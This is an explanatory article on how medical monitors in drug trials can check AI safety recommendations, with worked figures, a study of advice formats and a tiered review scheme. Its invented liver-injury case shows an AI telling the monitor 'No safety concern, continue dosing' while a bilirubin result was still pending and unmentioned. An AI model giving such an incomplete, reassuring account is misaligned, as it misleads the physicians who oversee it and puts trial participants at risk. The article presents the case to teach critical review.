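Waiting is also dangerous when the participant needs treatment for the event itself. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill, and that the threshold for treating shifts as the patient improves or deteriorates. The breathless man's doctors could wait two days for culture results while he was stable, but if he started to need oxygen, the same wait would be much riskier.

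In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet its standard for independent review, because the user is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. The agency also warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. In an emergency, the monitor should rely on the protocol's stopping rules and the doctors treating the patient, and use the AI system to find records rather than to choose the action.

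Every request for information should have a deadline and a default action if the deadline is missed. "Ask the hospital for the scan" can remain open for a week, so a better request is "If the hospital has not sent the scan by 16:00, withhold tonight's dose." Regulatory deadlines also still apply during the wait, so a sponsor may have to send an expedited report before it receives a biopsy result.

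### The harm of needless pauses

The monitor should not pause after every incomplete report. A participant whose tumour is shrinking may get worse during a pause, and some participants will not return to the trial afterwards.

A pause can also weaken the blinding. Someone may unblind a participant to find out whether the pause is necessary. If the sponsor pauses only the high-dose group, everyone involved may learn who was in it.

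Repeated pauses can leave a trial unable to answer its question. If pauses and withdrawals leave a trial with three-quarters of its planned participants, an 80% chance of detecting the benefit it was designed to find falls to about 68%. With half the participants, it falls to about 51%. A smaller trial also provides less evidence about harm, so the people who took part will have accepted the risks for a less useful result.

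The monitor should first check whether an alarm might be false. The system may have counted the same report twice, classified a planned hospital admission as an emergency, or searched so many event types that one was bound to look unusual. If the alarm still seems credible, the monitor should choose the smallest step that protects participants. Withholding one person's dose may be enough, or the sponsor could stop enrolling new participants while those who are benefiting stay on treatment under closer observation.

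A reassuring output needs a different check, because the system may not have received the information that would reveal a problem. The monitor may follow wrong advice to continue, which FDA calls an error of commission, or may never open the case because nothing prompted them to, which is an error of omission.

### Rewriting "no safety concern, continue dosing"

The man whose ALT is six times the upper limit of normal takes one tablet of the trial drug every morning. In this invented version of his case, the site took his blood on Monday, and on Tuesday afternoon the AI sends the medical monitor one line: "No safety concern, continue dosing."

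Before opening the recommendation, the monitor wrote, "Repeat liver tests. Need bilirubin before the next dose." According to its log, the system had received laboratory data up to 6:00 on Tuesday and the notes from Monday's visit. ALP and INR were normal, bilirubin was coded as pending, and a question to the site about paracetamol and herbal products was still open.

"Continue dosing" does not survive the check, because a high bilirubin or new symptoms would be a reason to stop the drug. Repeating the liver tests is right either way. The protocol allows a participant to miss a dose, and missing one tablet of this drug is harmless, so the monitor asks the site to withhold Wednesday's dose and telephones the laboratory. A better output would have read:

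> I recommend withholding Wednesday's 8:00 dose until the laboratory reports Monday's bilirubin, and repeating ALT, AST, ALP and bilirubin by Thursday whatever that result is. This advice uses laboratory data up to 6:00 on Tuesday and the notes from Monday's visit. ALT is six times the upper limit of normal, ALP and INR are normal, and the participant reported no symptoms on Monday. I have no information on his symptoms since then or on his use of paracetamol and herbal products. The treatment code is hidden, but this advice does not depend on it. If bilirubin is at least twice the upper limit, I recommend continuing to withhold the drug and reporting a potential Hy's law case. If he has new symptoms, I recommend continuing to withhold it and arranging an examination. If bilirubin is lower and he feels well, he can restart the drug before the repeat tests.

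The bilirubin may well be normal. If so, the man misses a few hours of treatment or one dose, and the original advice was right by luck.

The new version begins with one specific action, and some evidence supports that choice. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex sepsis cases each, with AI advice that was often poor. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats.

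| Format of the advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Two or three options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43% | 43% |
| No AI advice | 47% | – |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their advantage over physicians who had no advice could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a similar but better treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. A few who saw several options found the opposing suggestions frustrating.

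The same physicians also adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good, so a clear first line could lead a reader to follow poor advice. The rewritten output is meant to reduce that risk by recommending a step that is safe under every likely result and stating the conditions immediately after it. Sivaraman and colleagues did not test advice that states what information is missing, and their physicians were treating patients with sepsis, not reviewing safety reports.

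Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should fill in the second and third paragraphs of the output, using the access log, the codes for missing values and the protocol's list of required results. If the model writes them from its own account of what it read, it may leave out the same fact that it overlooked in its advice. The list of missing items should also be short. FDA recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first to avoid overloading the user, and a monitor who sees forty missing items under every recommendation will soon stop reading them.

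### If the review takes longer than the AI saves

A sponsor could reasonably object that if the monitor has to judge each case, inspect the log, list the gaps and call the site, it might be quicker to review the reports without AI.

How thoroughly a medical monitor reviews a recommendation should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it, so not every recommendation needs the full procedure.

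| If the advice is wrong | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to reverse | The system asks a site for a date it has already sent | Correct the error when someone notices it |
| Possible harm, easy to reverse | The system advises withholding one dose of a drug that is safe to interrupt | A two-line first judgement, the data cut-off and the one or two most important gaps |
| Serious harm, hard to reverse | The system advises giving the next dose after an unexplained illness | All seven steps, with a second physician if time allows |

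Suppose a monitor receives 40 recommendations in a day, of which 30 need two minutes to review, eight need ten minutes and two need 45 minutes. The reviews would take just under four hours, a little over half the time that 40 reviews would take at the pace of the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial. The review times in this example are invented, and a sponsor would have to measure its own.

The medical monitor should decide how closely to review a recommendation using facts they can check without the AI system, such as whether the event is serious, whether it affects the liver, heart or brain, and whether another dose is due soon. The level of review must not depend on the system's own rating of the case, because a system that lacks the bilirubin result may rate a liver injury as minor and send it for the lightest review.

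How easily someone would notice a mistake also matters. In its draft framework for AI in drug development, FDA recommends considering how severe the consequences of a wrong decision could be and how likely they are. It notes that some risk-management tools also include how easily people can detect the harm. Closing a report as harmless takes one click and is easy to reverse in principle, but it deserves more attention than that suggests because nobody may ever look at the report again.

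As a safeguard, a medical monitor can fully review a random sample of the cases that normally get the lightest review. If 3% of reassuring AI outputs are wrong, fully reviewing 50 of them gives about a 78% chance of finding at least one error. Finding several would be a reason to review that kind of case more closely.

The monitor should also keep a short record of each serious decision, with the monitor's first judgement, the AI output, the data cut-off, the missing facts and the reason for the final choice. If a case depends on information the monitor cannot see or an action the monitor cannot take alone, the monitor should send the case and its record to someone who can help. That may be an unblinded physician for a masked laboratory result, the data monitoring committee for a comparison between the arms, or the sponsor's senior safety staff for a pause in enrolment. The sponsor can later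 search these records for recommendations that failed for the same reason.

The procedure will still reduce the time savings. For the two hardest cases of the day, it may well take longer than an ordinary review, and the monitor might do better to call the site before consulting the AI system.
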